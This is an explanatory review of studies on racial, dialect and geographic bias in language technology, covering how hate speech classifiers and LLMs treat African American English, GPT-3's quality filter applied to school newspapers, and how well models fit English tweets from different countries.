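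In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on tweets that people had labeled, which let them calculate error rates. They used Blodgett and colleagues' model only to infer each tweet's dialect. One classifier wrongly called 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned ones. A second wrongly called 26.0% of harmless AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. But it also passed 30.5% of white-aligned problem tweets as harmless, compared with 4.2% of AAE ones.

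The labels are part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but the experiment shows that the "correct" labels depend on what the labelers know. Subject matter may also contribute. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that some topics were both strongly associated with AAE and disproportionately labeled abusive.

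### Comparison with self-reported race

Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each classifier gave to its main negative label.

| Label | AAE, inferred | White-aligned, inferred | Black, self-reported | White, self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 38.7 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
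| Abusive | 24.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 7.4 |

When race is self-reported, the first gap shrinks from 20.2 points to 6.5 and the second from 13.2 to 3.4. The two collections cover different people and periods, so the comparison isn't exact, but an auditor who used the gap between dialects as the gap between Black and white users would have overstated the racial gap roughly threefold. In the survey participants' tweets, the correlation between the AAE score and the author being Black was only 0.21.

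The small correlation is to be expected, because the method selects text that is typical of Black neighborhoods and untypical of others. The Black-aligned set contains 1.4% of the 59.2 million tweets. Even if Black users wrote only a tenth of the total, the set would hold at most about one in seven of their tweets. It leaves out the rest, including most of what Black users write in standard English.

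A stricter cutoff for a tweet's Black topic share doesn't necessarily give better examples of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues found that three grammatical constructions typical of the dialect were most common in tweets with a share of 70 to 80%, and less common above that, possibly because the tweets with the highest shares are shorter. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (Dacon, 2022) used only tweets above 99%, which averaged seven words.

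*User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, 2018), the source of the survey data, provides the most direct check on location-based labels. The researchers trained classifiers on Blodgett and colleagues' labels and tested them on about 3,900 Twitter users who had reported their own race. The table gives concordance statistics, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means one no better than chance.

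| Basis of the prediction | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, location-based labels for users | 0.729 | 0.579 | 0.560 | 0.645 |
| Text, location-based labels for messages | 0.802 | 0.700 | 0.614 | 0.718 |
| Text, self-reported labels | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| Surname, census shares | 0.634 | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.678 |

Location-based labels worked best for Black users, for whom they clearly beat surnames, and worst for Asian users. The classifier in the top row averaged 0.970 when predicting location-based labels for users it had not seen, but only 0.63 when predicting self-reported race. A classifier can therefore score very well when it is trained and tested on the same kind of label, even if the labels are poor. Some of the drop may reflect differences between the two sets of users, but the classifier trained on self-reported labels did better despite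 having far fewer users to learn from.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar give several reasons to distrust the location-based labels. Census figures go out of date, Twitter users differ from their neighbors, and people often post from work or while traveling. People who share their coordinates also differ from other Twitter users. Blodgett and colleagues considered it reasonable to compare races within this group, but the comparison is sound only if sharing a location selects similar kinds of people from each race.

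Text also identifies some Black users better than others. In matched samples with self-reported labels, the classifiers were more accurate for people under 26 than for older people (0.878 against 0.759), and for people earning under $40,000 than for those earning more (0.853 against 0.770). BISG has a similar weakness in richer neighborhoods. An audit that selects Black users by their language is therefore likely to underrepresent those who are older or better off.

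### Newer tests of the same tweets

Two tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that dialect gaps persist, but neither includes a leading commercial model. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an older toxicity classifier whose developers now recommend a successor, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the difference. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so some of the high scores may have been correct.

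*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a better-controlled test that holds the content of each tweet constant. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE. They asked six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Any meaning lost in the first translation should also be missing from the second AAE version, so a model that changes its answer only for the standard version is probably reacting to dialect.

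For Gemma 3, Phi-4, Phi-3 and Mistral Small 3.1, translation into standard English changed the label of 15 to 22% of tweets. The published figures imply that the second AAE version changed only about 3 to 8% of labels, so most of the effect seems to come from dialect. For Llama 3.1 70B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about half the labels changed with either version. The researchers report that dialect determines the label for up to 48% of tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label, but the highest figures come from these two unstable models. A model whose labels change often will sometimes give both AAE versions the same label by chance and the standard English version a different one. The rates also don't measure whether AAE receives the more negative label.

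All six models also assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one, even after an AAE opening. Part of that preference may arise because a language model wrote the standard versions while people wrote the AAE ones, and models tend to assign high probability to machine-written text. When the researchers asked the models directly which continuation better fit an AAE opening, Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time and Phi-4 chose it 40.1% of the time.

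These results do not show whether the best models of late 2026 still have the large gaps in language identification and hate speech detection found in 2017 and 2019. Tonneau and colleagues included GPT-5.2, but found that dialect is a poor substitute for other cues to race.

Auditors also compare language models' writing with the 2013 tweets. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) uses 110,000 of them as a human baseline for text by Llama, Gemma and GPT models. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American raters on average disagreed that excerpts from a set of real tweets contained AAE features (−0.57), but agreed that GPT's imitations did (0.99). Models may exaggerate the dialect, or many real tweets may show few signs of it, so the baseline needs to be chosen with care.

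### School newspapers and GPT-3's training text

Place can also show whose writing goes into a model. Developers collect far more web text than they want and filter it for "high quality" text. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI used a classifier that separated books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They linked each school to figures for its ZIP code and county.

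The filter gives each article a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is high quality. In a regression on the average scores of 968 schools, scores were higher in urban counties, in ZIP codes with more graduates and more expensive homes, and at larger schools. Each effect was modest. A doubling of home values, for example, was associated with an increase of 1 percentage point. But the effects add up, and the regression predicts that a school in a fully urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

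All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the subject of an article mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so if students in cities write more about national politics, some of the urban advantage comes from their choice of subject.

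School resources are another possible explanation, since a rich school may have a trained journalism teacher and more time for editing. Gururangan and colleagues included school size and the student-teacher ratio in their analysis, but these only partly measure resources. Other tests weaken the argument that the filter was correctly favoring better writing from richer schools. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, and its scores for 12,100 English exam essays depended far more on the assigned question than on the examiners' marks.

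The study is limited as evidence about demographic groups. A ZIP code can contain several very different schools, and the students who write for a newspaper may not resemble their classmates. All the schools used the same website template, which probably excludes the poorest schools. The main regression also leaves out racial composition, so it shows a preference for text from richer, more educated and more urban places, but does not show a preference for white writers.

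Newer filters can remove even more dialect text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) searched training collections for African American Language, another name for the dialect, using linguistic features instead of location. The dialect made up about 0.07% of documents in C4, a 2019 web collection, and 0.11% in a version made without C4's list of banned words. It made up 0.03% of FineWeb, a 2024 collection, and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. A filter for educational pages will also remove song lyrics and casual conversation, where the dialect is common, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifier rates the dialect itself lower. Running the school newspapers through these filters would be a useful next test, because the type of text would stay the same.

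### English from around the world

Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, compared countries instead of neighborhoods. They collected English tweets from within 25 kilometers of 927 airports and measured how well two families of small models from 2022, OPT and BLOOM, predicted them. The measure was perplexity:

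perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(w_i | earlier words))

where N is the number of words (or word pieces) and P is the probability that the model gave to each one. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a lower value means a better fit.

To limit differences in subject, the researchers chose 250 common words, such as "money", "school" and "family", and built samples with one tweet for each word. They expressed perplexity in standard deviations from the average of all samples. For the largest OPT model, the averages were −1.17 for the United States and −0.84 for the United Kingdom, but +1.06 for India and +1.38 for Malaysia. Most of the OPT and BLOOM models fit text from nearly the same places well, and the pattern was similar for larger and smaller models.

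National wealth, population size and the amount of international air travel did not explain the pattern. Places also varied within countries, with a standard deviation of 0.19 in the United Kingdom and 1.29 in India, so a national average describes many Indian cities badly.

The shared keywords control only loosely for topic. Two tweets containing "school" may be about different things, and tweets from India may mention people and places that rarely appeared in the models' training data. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity cannot separate unfamiliar facts from unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. The writers also may not represent the local population. One BLOOM model fit English tweets from Mongolia better than those from Australia, perhaps because visitors and highly educated residents wrote many of the Mongolian tweets.

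Poor fit also does not necessarily mean poor service, because a model may assign low probability to text in Malaysian English and still answer a question in it correctly. To measure how well the model serves people in each place, an auditor would have to give it a task with known answers, written in the English of that place.
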